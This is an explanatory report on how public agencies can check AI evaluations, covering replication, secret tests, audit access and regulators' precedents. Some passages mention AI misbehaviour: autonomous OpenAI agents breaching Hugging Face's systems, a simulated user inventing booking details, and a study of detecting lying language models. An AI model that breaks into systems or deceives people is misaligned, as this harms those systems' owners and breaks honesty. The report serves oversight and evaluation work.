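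"Fully reproduced" is a demanding standard. The team checked whether each published number fell within the range that contained 95% of its new results. In Xiao and colleagues' study of software that reads computer logs, 25 of the 32 results checked fell within that range, and some of the others missed narrowly. Even an exact repeat would miss one or two of the 32 by chance, on average. The standard can also be too lenient. In a study of security flaws by Zhou and colleagues, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, so widely different published figures would have counted as reproduced.

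The researchers chose not to contact the original authors, because their help could have introduced bias. The study is therefore a good test of published materials, but not of whether the findings were true. Under the same rule, Singapore's 89.9% on GSM8K would have remained an unexplained failure. The sample also covers only one field, and the reruns used only one company's models, so the proportions may not apply to tests that governments use.

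The reasons for failure are more likely to apply elsewhere. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and 15 provided too little to be usable. Eight did not identify the model used. Sixteen had a conference badge for reusable materials, but about a year later half of those did not meet the badge's requirements. An agency should therefore have someone run the code before it relies on a badge.

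### When the model is no longer available

Even with good materials, researchers cannot rerun a study if the model it used is no longer available. At least four of the 18 studies that had looked suitable for a rerun depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found that a hosting service can withdraw models within weeks of their use in a study. The study measured whether eight open models gave the same answer when asked repeatedly to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar collected the results through a commercial hosting service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn four of the eight, and ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study. Because the models are open, someone with suitable hardware could probably still run copies of some of them, but could not be sure that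 the copies matched what the service had provided.

Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, so the study's conclusions could be audited without a new run. Only one of seven claims and assumptions remained strongly supported. The least consistent model stayed in last place in 99% of resamples of the prompts, but the top model stayed first in only 68%. Changing the rule for combining repeated measurements altered the results for four of the eight models.

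In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, were structurally inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew the claim after realising that a 60-second time limit in the study's software might have cut them off. Sarkar could not confirm this explanation from the logs, and the original models were no longer available to run again.

A public body that wants a rerun should therefore arrange it before or soon after the first result, rather than wait until someone disputes the decision a year later. It could also include an open model in the original test and keep a copy of that model. Future evaluators could then check that their set-up reproduces the model's original score, even after the commercial chatbot has changed.

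### Who is able to replicate

Several public institutes can now run tests of this kind, but some have had more opportunities than others. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the network's ten members did in its three published joint exercises. The UK and Singapore ran models in all three, and Australia ran them in the later two. The United States, Japan, France, Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran models in one. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran any.

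Canada's place on that list suggests that national income is not the whole explanation. In joint exercises, one institute often runs the models while others translate prompts and check answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore tested two open models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia independently repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, with the same settings and slightly different computing environments. The tests in the other eight languages were not independently repeated.

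This division of work is efficient, but it can leave errors undetected. In the exercise on agents, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the judges.

A participant's role can change over time. Korea translated and annotated in the second exercise, and in the third it also ran variations of the tests. By June 2026 it had built one of the two laboratories in its study with Singapore.

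Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records have limits. A report may describe the leading institutes' work in more detail, and it cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. An agency looking for a second evaluator should still ask for evidence that the evaluator has run a comparable test itself, because being listed as a participant does not prove that it has.

Some evaluations need little computing power, but evaluators may lack lasting access to it. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, including one in which Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on advanced graphics processors. All twelve relied on temporary grants, credits or arrangements with partners, so none had secured the means to repeat its work on later models. An evaluator that depends on a developer's free credits may also hesitate to publish a failed replication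 of that developer's results.

### Errors that replication repeats

Two teams can get the same result because they made the same mistake. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes a grader that works out the correct final state by running the reference solution in the agent's environment, and never undoes the changes. If the software reads the environment only after the agent's session has ended, it credits the agent with the reference solution's work. In the benefits test, this would be like entering the correct details in the claimant's file and then crediting the chatbot with them. Everyone who reran the code would get the same inflated score.

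The Singapore and Korean laboratories had a smaller version of this problem because both used Model D as the judge and the simulated user. Reviewers from the two institutes checked a sample of runs and agreed with D's grades on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's, which makes a large shared grading error unlikely. D was less dependable as the simulated user. In one run, the agent said it could not verify a flight booking, and D replied with an invented confirmation number, flight times and price. If two laboratories use the same simulated user, both can end up measuring how an agent treats an unrealistic customer.

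A replication is more informative when the second team replaces the parts most likely to be wrong. For the benefits test, a university could keep the 300 enquiries but use a different judge and have benefits specialists play some of the claimants. If the score stayed about the same, the agency could be more confident that the score did not depend on the original judge or simulated claimant. An error in the reference answers would still affect both results, so someone would have to check the answers against the law.

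### Little reward for checking

Even when a replication is possible, few people have a reason to do it. Angermeir and colleagues say that software engineering has historically lacked a culture of replication, though they say this has improved. By the costs they report, running the models for their five reruns cost only about $590. The larger expense was the work of five researchers, who built software to run other people's code and tracked down missing files. After such work, a team may only have confirmed what someone else already published.

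Tests of agents cost more because each run can take the model hours. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most capable models has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They argue that losing the logs of an agent test means, in practice, losing the experiment, because few teams will pay to run it again.

A public body can supply the missing reward for replication by paying for one as part of the original contract. It should choose the second team itself and pay the same fee whether or not the result agrees with the original. If the budget is small, the second team can reanalyse all the logs and rerun only a random sample of the tasks. The public body should also publish failed replications where it can, since another government may be about to buy the same test.

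## Checking evaluations that cannot be published

Another team can repeat an evaluation only if it can obtain the test items, and some evaluation builders have good reasons to withhold them. Publishing the items lets outsiders find wrong answers and impossible tasks, but developers train models on text from the internet, so published items can end up in the next model's training data. Items about chemical weapons or cyberattacks might also teach readers something dangerous.

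Contamination, a model's earlier exposure to the items, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Suppose a model would get 60% of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score:

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 60% = 68%

To prevent this, some builders use a held-out test, whose items they keep from developers and the public, as Scale does with DualChem. This protection weakens as the test is used. When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the items and could store them. A developer who can submit unlimited new versions can also keep whichever changes raise the score, which adapts the model to the hidden items even if the developer never reads them. The evaluator therefore needs to cap submissions and agree with the developer on what it may store.

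### Secret items, secret models and secret results

People may call an evaluation secret because outsiders cannot see its test items, the model or the results. Each kind of secrecy blocks different checks.

| What is secret | What outsiders cannot do | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Solve the tasks, correct the answer key, rerun the test | Question the scoring rule, recalculate the score from item-by-item marks |
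| The model | Rerun the test on it, confirm which version the evaluator tested | Read the items, try the grader on known answers, run other models |
| The results and logs | Recalculate the score, find exclusions, look for cheating | Read the items, run the test on any model they can use |

The benefits contractor could withhold its simulated enquiries because they contain claimants' personal details. It could still publish each chatbot's score on every enquiry, with the enquiries identified only by number. A statistician could then check the average scores and the comparison between chatbots, but not whether the reference answers were correct.

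### NIST's sealed tests

In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data they should never have seen. A data provider, such as a laboratory, gives NIST an original dataset and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the test in its closed environment. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material that is not classified. The data provider also knows the test items, so it must keep them secret too.

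For each test, NIST publishes the task, the number of trials, the origin of the reference labels and the scoring formula. It also plans to publish every eligible model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty. AITE began with three tests and the results of one example model, which NIST's *AITE Overview* identifies only as an open-source model from autumn 2025.

The evidence that the labels are correct varies between the tests. In one test, models identify the state of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap electrons, from 641 images. Four experts independently inspected all the labelled diagrams for NIST (2026) and agreed with the labels. In the genomics test, models judge whether lists of genetic variants match 10,000 images of DNA data. NIST (2026) relied on earlier validation of the approach and an expert's spot checks to support these labels. In the public safety test, models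 judge whether sets of three video frames show an emergency. NIST (2026) used people's annotations of scripted videos as the labels but gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

Outsiders cannot see the images, but they can use the formulas to check whether the example model's scores make sense. The genomics score is the average of two error rates, one for accepting wrong lists and one for rejecting correct ones. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50. NIST's *AITE Test Results* page lists the example model's score as 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.57. Difficult images could explain a score near 0.50, but not one reliably above it. The images may contain patterns that mislead the model, the software may have misread some answers, or some labels may be wrong. Someone with the logs and a few dozen images could probably find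 out which of these happened, but an outsider has to ask NIST.

The quantum score has a similar oddity with a more innocent explanation. A model that gave each of the three states a probability of one third would have a mean squared error of at most:

((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 ≈ 0.22

The example model's error was 0.27. A model that always gave 100% confidence and was wrong 40% of the time would score about the same, so overconfidence alone may explain the example model's error.

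The public safety formula raises a question about what the published number means. It treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes that 1% of scenes show one. After NIST's adjustment to make the score easier to interpret, the formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.07, so either it raised no false alarms or NIST published the unadjusted score. A score of 0.07 would be excellent in the first case, but in the second it would be about seven times worse than the score of a system that never raised an alarm. NIST could easily say which explanation is right, but if the formula had been secret, nobody outside NIST would have known to ask. A fire service might also reject the test based on the formula alone, because it would rather check 20 false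 alarms than miss a fire.

NIST warns that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new data, so an agency would still need evidence about its own use.

### A framework with an undisclosed method

The White House has withheld the method of its AI testing framework as well as the test items. The framework is voluntary and tests the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it.

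That does not appear to have changed by early December. Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. In September the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

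On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within government. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the office refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

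Outsiders can therefore check much less of this framework than of AITE. Without the metrics, they cannot tell whether the score penalises the right mistakes or whether a model that does nothing would pass. Companies that previewed the framework can also prepare for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and right wants the document published.

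Some secrecy may be justified, since details of a hacking test could help an attacker or let a developer train for it. But a government could keep the tasks secret and still describe what a test is for, who checked the grader and how a developer can dispute a result. NIST publishes much more than that about tests whose items it also needs to protect.

### Sample items and vetted reviewers

The simplest way to let outsiders check a secret test is to release a few of its items. The builder numbers all the items, an outsider picks some at random, and the builder publishes those and removes them from the test. Readers can then judge their wording, difficulty and answers.

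If an expert checks 30 items and finds no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty items is still nearly 10%, which would be almost 60 items on a 600-item test.

Vetted reviewers can read the parts of an evaluation that cannot be published. The agency first chooses people who know the subject, hold any necessary security clearance and have no financial interest in the result. These reviewers read and solve test items in a secure room, try the grader on answers whose correct grades are known, and examine the logs. They then publish a statement of what they checked, what they found and what the builder did not let them see.

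*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for auditing AI companies. Some information would go only to part of the audit team, who would view it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry.

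When vetted reviewers check an evaluation, the public learns that competent people examined it and what they concluded. The public still has to trust them, and a small group can all miss the same problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. The researchers think the top two levels are not yet feasible. A benefits test is much simpler to examine than a whole company, but its reviewers could also fail to notice that the contractor had deleted logs.

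### A second secret set

Testing on new items, as in a replication, can also reveal contamination. The builder has different people write a second set of items to the same specification and keeps it unused. The evaluator then runs several models on both sets. If a model has learned the first set, its score should drop more on the second set than the other models' scores do.

Suppose each set has 300 enquiries. The contractor's chatbot scores 78% on the old set and 66% on the new one, while three other chatbots each score three points lower on the new set. Their three-point drop suggests that the new enquiries are slightly harder, which leaves nine points of the contractor's drop unexplained. If the enquiries are independent, the standard error of that nine-point gap is at most about 4.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

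The comparison would not show how the chatbot was exposed to the first set. Its developer might have trained it on leaked enquiries, or the contractor might have tuned the prompts on them. The comparison would also not reveal any fault in the specification, because both sets would share it. If all four chatbots had been exposed to the first set, the extra drop could disappear and the new set would just look harder.

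### A fingerprint published before the test

A builder can prove that it has not changed a secret test by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the test in advance. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and no publicly known method can produce a second file with the same hash.

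The procedure would work like this for the benefits test:

1. The contractor puts the enquiries, reference answers, judge's instructions, scoring code and exclusion rules in one file.
2. It adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and confirm the guess by computing the hash.
3. It publishes the hash with a date, before it gets access to the chatbot.
4. After the test, it gives the file and the random number to a reviewer.
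5. The reviewer computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

If the two match, the file has not changed since the published date. The contractor has in effect preregistered a document that it cannot show to the public, so it could not have rewritten a reference answer or added a rule to exclude timeouts after seeing the results.

A variation called a Merkle tree strengthens the sample-item remedy. The builder hashes every item separately, each with its own random number, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that one. To prove later that an item was in the test, the builder reveals the item, its random number and the hashes needed to recompute the published one, at most ten for a 600-item test. An auditor can choose the sample after the hash is public, when the builder can no longer replace a poor item with a better one.

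A fingerprint does not show that a test is good, since a test full of wrong answers can be hashed too. It also does not show that the evaluator ran the test in the file, or that the model had never seen the items. A dishonest builder could publish fingerprints of several versions in different places and later reveal only the most convenient version. Requiring the builder to file a single fingerprint with the agency would prevent that.

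### Running the test inside protected hardware

Sometimes the builder of an evaluation will not show its test items to the developer, and the developer will not share its model. They could run the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded.

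The test's builder and the model's developer first inspect and agree on a program that will run the test, and record its hash. The builder encrypts the test items and the developer encrypts the model, and each keeps its own key. The processor loads the program, computes its hash and produces an attestation by signing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the recorded one, then sends its key directly to the protected environment. The program runs the test there and releases only the score and the hashes of the items and the model. Anyone with those hashes and the attestation can check which program, items and model produced the score.

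Secure hardware connects the secret test to a particular run, which a fingerprint alone cannot do. It does not prove that the test items are good, or that the model inside the hardware is the one the public uses. To check that the models match, an agency would need the developer to publish the hash of the deployed model, and would need some way to confirm that hash. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

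Tests with fewer parts fit this arrangement better. A multiple-choice law test needs only the items and the model. The benefits test also needs the simulated claimant, the mock case files and the LLM judge, which would all have to be inside the protected environment to avoid leaking information. If the agreed program releases only the score, nobody can check the logs for cheating, so it should also release some logs to vetted reviewers.

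### How much access a checker needs

Negotiations over secret material often concern how much of the model an outsider may see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps an audit compared with more data and more computing power. They studied audits of models, not of evaluations, but an agency faces the same trade-offs when it asks a developer for evidence.

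The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model a probe could see, from only the model's answers to its internal layers. They also varied the number of queries a probe could make and the probe's size, which represented computing power. They repeated each combination 64 times on three tasks.

One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between groups is the difference between the classifier's average outputs for each group, so the outputs already contain most of what the auditor needs.

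In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Success was measured as the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 means guessing. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to some internal layers added more. An agency that suspects a developer of substituting answers therefore may not be able to make up for missing access by asking more questions.

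The last task was to detect lies by four language models. Access to one internal layer raised scores by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98.

The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse. The researchers think the probes may have learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

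An agency should not base the terms of a real audit on these numbers. Two of the tasks used small classifiers trained on artificial data, and many of the lies came from models instructed to deceive. Other audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. The study does give an agency a reason to decide what it wants to find out before it negotiates access, because the most valuable kind of access depends on the question.

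### Conclusions without the evidence behind them

Even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to show readers what it saw. Suppose an outside evaluator uses a developer's internal data to estimate that the developer's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier. Before publication, the developer redacts most of the evidence for the estimate, saying it could help competitors speed up their research.

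The reason for the redaction would be plausible, since details of what speeds up research at one laboratory could help another. Readers would know the estimate and that the evaluator had access to the data, but they could not check whether the redacted evidence supports a doubling or fits a smaller increase equally well.

The evaluator should at least disclose the redactions, so readers know how much of the case is missing. A government that wants to act on the estimate could ask for the full report under confidentiality and have a second evaluator examine it. The first evaluator could also state what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone.

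The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a wider concern. What an evaluator with access finds still depends on its questions, time and tools. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation that followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by autonomous OpenAI agents. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Almost nobody else had such access, but the researchers could not have answered any new question that occurred to them during the visit.

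The same applies if the benefits agency's contractor offers to let a reviewer "see everything" for an afternoon. The agency should ask whether the reviewer can choose the enquiries, run the grader, keep notes and publish a finding that the contractor dislikes. These freedoms are close to the ones AEF-1 specifies. A reviewer who only watches a demonstration could truthfully report seeing the whole test without knowing whether its answers are right.

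## From checks to an adoption decision

A test usually passes some checks and fails others. Its items may be good and its logs complete, for example, while its LLM judge misses half of the serious errors. The agency must still give the builder one of four answers.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The evidence supports the planned use |
| Adopt for a limited use | The evidence supports a narrower claim than the agency hoped to make |
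| Send back for repair | A serious fault remains, but the builder can fix it and the agency can check the fix |
| Reject | The test measures the wrong thing, the builder withholds essential records, or a repair would cost more than another test |

### Faults that stop adoption and faults that narrow it

A fault should stop adoption if it could reverse the agency's decision and nobody can say how large its effect is. If an agent that does nothing can pass, a high score is no evidence of ability. A score also means little if the model had access to the answers beforehand, or if nobody has compared the judge's marks with those of people who know the subject. The agency can stop adoption without rejecting the method, since a builder can often fix a scoring rule in a day.

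Other faults still leave the score valid, but within limits that the agency can write down. If all the items are in English, the score applies only to work in English. If there are only 100 items, the test can show large differences between agents but not small ones.

Whether a fault rules out an evaluation method also depends on how the public body will use it. Suppose a judge overlooks the same share of errors in every agent's work. The body could not use the judge's marks to prove that an agent makes serious errors less than 10% of the time, but it could still use them to tell which of two agents makes more of them.

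Agencies need a rule for missing records, because a test's builder might otherwise gain by withholding them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators of AI systems treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. An agency checking a test can likewise report insufficient evidence and wait for the records before adopting it.

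### Why a single quality score misleads

An agency might prefer to mark each check out of 100 and average the marks. A single number makes tests easy to compare, and a builder who loses will find it harder to call the decision arbitrary. But an average lets good results make up for a fatal one. Suppose a test gets 95 on five checks and 10 on the sixth, because its grader passes empty answers:

(5 × 95 + 10) / 6 ≈ 81

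A test with 78 on every check would rank lower, although it is the only one of the two whose scores mean anything.

Changing the weights does not help. If the pass mark is 75 and the other checks all get 95, a check with a mark of 10 brings the total below the pass mark only if its weight, w, is large enough:

95(1 − w) + 10w < 75, so w > 0.235

Any of the six checks could uncover a fatal fault, so each would need more than 23.5% of the weight. The six weights would then total more than 141%, when they can only total 100%.

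Averaging the results of the checks fails because the parts of an evaluation depend on each other. For example, a perfect answer key is useless if the grader doesn't use it. Before the review starts, the agency can list the findings that would stop adoption, which lets it treat builders consistently without a total score.

### A worked case: a test of summarising agents

The agency, the vendor and all the figures in this case are invented.

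A procurement agency is setting up a contract worth $4 million a year, through which government departments will buy agents that summarise long files. Twelve agents are competing. A vendor offers a test of 240 items, each with a folder of documents and an instruction to write a one-page summary. An LLM judge passes or fails each summary, and the score is the share that pass.

The agency wants to use the test to cut the twelve agents to about five. It also wants to use the test to show that at least 90% of the winner's summaries contain no serious error, which would let officials rely on the summaries without opening the files. A serious error is a wrong or missing fact that could change a reader's decision.

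The agency does the cheaper checks first so that it finds any fatal fault before spending much. The only exception is a check repeated after a repair. The costs below include staff time at $80 an hour, computing and fees.

| Check | Staff hours | Cost | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate statistical power | 2 | $160 | The test can reliably separate agents about seven points apart |
| Try known answers on the judge | 10 | $850 | The judge passes all 240 empty summaries |
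| Read the documentation | 12 | $960 | The vendor also sells one of the twelve agents |
| Repeat the known answers after a repair | 3 | $290 | Empty summaries now fail |
| Run a small batch and read 60 logs | 16 | $1,530 | The software works, and no agent took a shortcut |
| Read and solve 40 random items | 40 | $3,200 | Two reference answers are wrong, and no folder contains scans or tables |
| Have two specialists mark 200 summaries | 110 | $8,950 | The judge missed 21 of 40 serious errors |
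| Pay a contractor to rerun the test | 15 | $19,200 | Not bought |

The power figure assumes that two agents get different results on 15% of the items. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.15/240), or 2.5 points, and 2.8 times that is about seven points.

After spending 12 hours and $1,010, the agency found that the judge passed the empty summaries, a fault that ruled out adopting the test as it stood. The vendor had told the judge to fail any summary that contained a false statement, and an empty summary contains none. The agency finished reading the documentation so that it could list all its objections at once, then sent the test back. Two weeks later the vendor returned version 1.3, in which the judge also checks each summary for a set of essential facts.

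Starting with the cheapest check is a good rule of thumb, but the best order also depends on how likely each check is to end the review. If the checks are independent, and each has a cost c and a probability p of ending the review, the agency minimizes its expected cost by running them in order of c/p, smallest first. Suppose the known-answer check costs $850 and has a 20% chance of ending the review, while the specialists' marking costs $8,950 and has a 40% chance. Starting with the known answers would cost an average of $850 + 0.8 × $8,950 = $8,010, and the reverse order would average $8,950 + 0.6 × $850 = $9,460.

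The specialists marked 100 summaries from a strong agent and 100 from a weak one.

| Agent | Passed by the judge | Passed by the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 93% | 87% |
| Weaker agent | 84% | 73% |

The judge ranked the agents in the same order as the specialists, so the test can probably identify weak agents. But the judge scored both too high, and the stronger agent met the 90% requirement only on the judge's marks. With 100 summaries, the 95% interval around the specialists' 87% runs from about 80% to 94%, so the agent may be good enough, but the vendor's test cannot show that it is.

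The agency therefore adopted the test for a limited use. Its decision letter set these conditions:

- Departments may use scores from version 1.3 to draw up a shortlist, and may not cite them as a reason to leave the files unread.
- The scores apply to typed documents in English, without scans or tables.
- The agency will exclude an agent only if it scores at least eight points below the fifth-placed agent, and only after a specialist has read ten of its failed summaries.
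- The score of the vendor's own agent does not count, because the vendor has seen the items. The agency will test that agent on new ones.
- The vendor will correct the two reference answers and change nothing else without telling the agency.
- The approval ends after twelve months.
- The agency will consider the wider use if the judge misses no more than 10% of at least 100 serious errors and an outside team gets a similar score.

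The margin is eight points, rather than the seven in the power calculation, because the agency will compare many agents at once. The specialist's reading adds a further safeguard, since two agents provide little evidence of how the judge treats the other ten.

The checks took 193 hours and cost $15,940. The contractor's rerun would have more than doubled the cost, and the agency decided it wasn't justified for a shortlist because every agent on the list would face more tests. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, applies the same reasoning to AI systems by making the rigour of testing proportional to the possible harm and reserving measures such as external audits for high-risk uses. The rerun would be worth buying if officials were going to rely on the summaries alone.

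### How nuclear and drug regulators accept outside methods

Other regulators have long relied on methods they did not build. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the computer simulations that reactor operators and their suppliers use to predict what would happen in an accident. It issued Regulatory Guide 1.203 for the developers of these methods and a companion review plan for its own staff (NRC, *Regulatory Guide*, 2006). An operator that proposes an unapproved method should expect a review.

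The companion plan, NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), starts with a check for completeness. If documents are missing, the staff list them in a letter to the applicant and do not begin the detailed review. The documentation has to be clear enough for a qualified engineer to follow without asking the developer. Reviewers then compare the simulation's predictions with experiments, both on single physical processes and on whole systems. All comparisons must use one frozen version of the simulation, because even a small change can affect results that seemed unrelated.

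The plan also warns reviewers about compensating errors, which cancel out and leave a correct result. In one example, a simulation predicted the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing well but was wrong about how much of the reactor core was filled with steam. The NRC wants the "right answer for the right reasons". An LLM judge can make compensating errors too. If it passes ten bad summaries and fails ten good ones, the overall score is right even though 20 of the marks are wrong.

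The combined uncertainty must be smaller than the safety margin. Similarly, an agent's score on the summarising test should exceed the 90% requirement by more than the test's margin of error, including any error from the judge.

At the end of the review, the staff accept the method, accept it with restrictions, or reject it. Their report lists what they did not review and why. The commission has found that it can legally enforce a restriction only if the method's documentation includes it. The procurement agency could likewise have the vendor print any restrictions in the test's manual, where a department that never saw the decision letter would find them.

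The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with the laboratory procedures that drug companies use to measure the purity and strength of their products. Its *Q2(R2) Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2024), a non-binding guide based on an international agreement, calls for the company to show that its procedure is fit for its intended purpose. The company writes down the purpose and pass criteria before the study starts, then tests the procedure on reference materials whose identity or purity it has documented.

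How much evidence the company needs depends on what the procedure is for. If the procedure only confirms which substance is present, the company normally has to show that it can distinguish that substance from others. If the procedure measures how much is present, the company also has to show that it is accurate and precise. The procurement agency similarly accepted less evidence for a shortlist than for a claim about the error rate.

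When a method changes, both regulators adjust how much work they require. The FDA's guide calls for partial or full revalidation, depending on which aspects of performance the change affects, and moving a procedure to another laboratory can also call for new evidence. Under its graded approach, the NRC considers how new the change is, how complex the accident is, how conservative the method is, and how much the plant has changed. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002), NRC staff added the graded approach after nuclear companies complained about the burden of full reviews for small changes.

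### Where the comparison fails

AI models change much faster than drugs or reactors. The NRC published the first draft of its guide for comment in December 2000 and finished it five years later. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a five-year process would span about 30 releases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes in a system's configuration make it hard to generalise from particular tests to a decision to buy.

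AI systems change quickly, so both a test's results and the check of the test itself can go out of date. A procedure for measuring a drug stays useful because the molecule stays the same. The judge in the summarising test missed about half of the serious errors made by this year's agents. Next year's agents may make rarer and subtler errors, and the judge could miss nearly all of them.

Reference values are also scarce. A nuclear engineer can compare a simulation with an experiment or an exact solution, but there is no exact answer to compare a summary with. The nearest substitute is the agreed opinion of specialists, who cost $8,950 in the invented case and will sometimes disagree. Nobody has a reliable method for answering some questions, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to tell clients when they ask such a question.

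Finally, a developer can train a model on leaked test items, a problem drug laboratories don't face with their assays. An approval for an AI test therefore needs to expire after a short time, and the test items need to be kept secure.

Public bodies would still do well to copy the regulators' habits of checking for completeness, freezing the version, setting criteria in advance and writing down the limits, but it would be a mistake to assume, as the regulators do, that an approved method will stay good for years.

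### Who could do the checking

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | It knows the intended use | It may lack statisticians or subject specialists |
| A national institute | One technical review can serve many agencies | It may be busy, and one mistake reaches everyone |
| A contractor | It can often start quickly | It may want repeat business from whoever hired it |
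| An accredited body | An outsider has checked its competence | Accreditation for AI evaluations hardly exists yet |

Agencies could save money by sharing a review. If 20 agencies each repeated the checks in the invented case, they would spend about $319,000 in total. If a national institute did the checks once and each agency spent $960 on deciding whether the test suited its own purpose, the total would be about $35,000. Each agency would still have to make that decision itself, because the institute cannot know whether that agency's files contain scans.

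Contractors can fill gaps in skill, though there may not be enough of them. NTIA, a US government agency, reported in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) that commenters worried that too few people could evaluate AI systems and that auditors could become captured by the companies that hire them. Capture is less of a danger when the adopting agency, rather than the vendor, chooses and pays the checker, as the procurement agency would have done.

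An outside checker also needs a method. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines interviews, a rubric and a report template. It examines how people built a system as well as how the system performs. The researchers tried it on two AI tools, including one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and describe their evidence as early. The method covers AI systems, not tests, but an agency could borrow the idea by interviewing the people who wrote a test's items.

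### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposes a US federal body to act as an intermediary between AI developers and their auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system.

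The proposal argues that AI developers now either test their own products or choose who does, which people would not accept for cars, aircraft or medicines. If a neutral body assigns the auditor, a developer cannot choose a lenient one. The proposal also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise, so Congress should ensure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors.

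The proposal is about auditing AI developers, but it could also help public bodies that adopt tests. An accreditation scheme could require auditors to show that their tests work, and those public bodies could then use that evidence.

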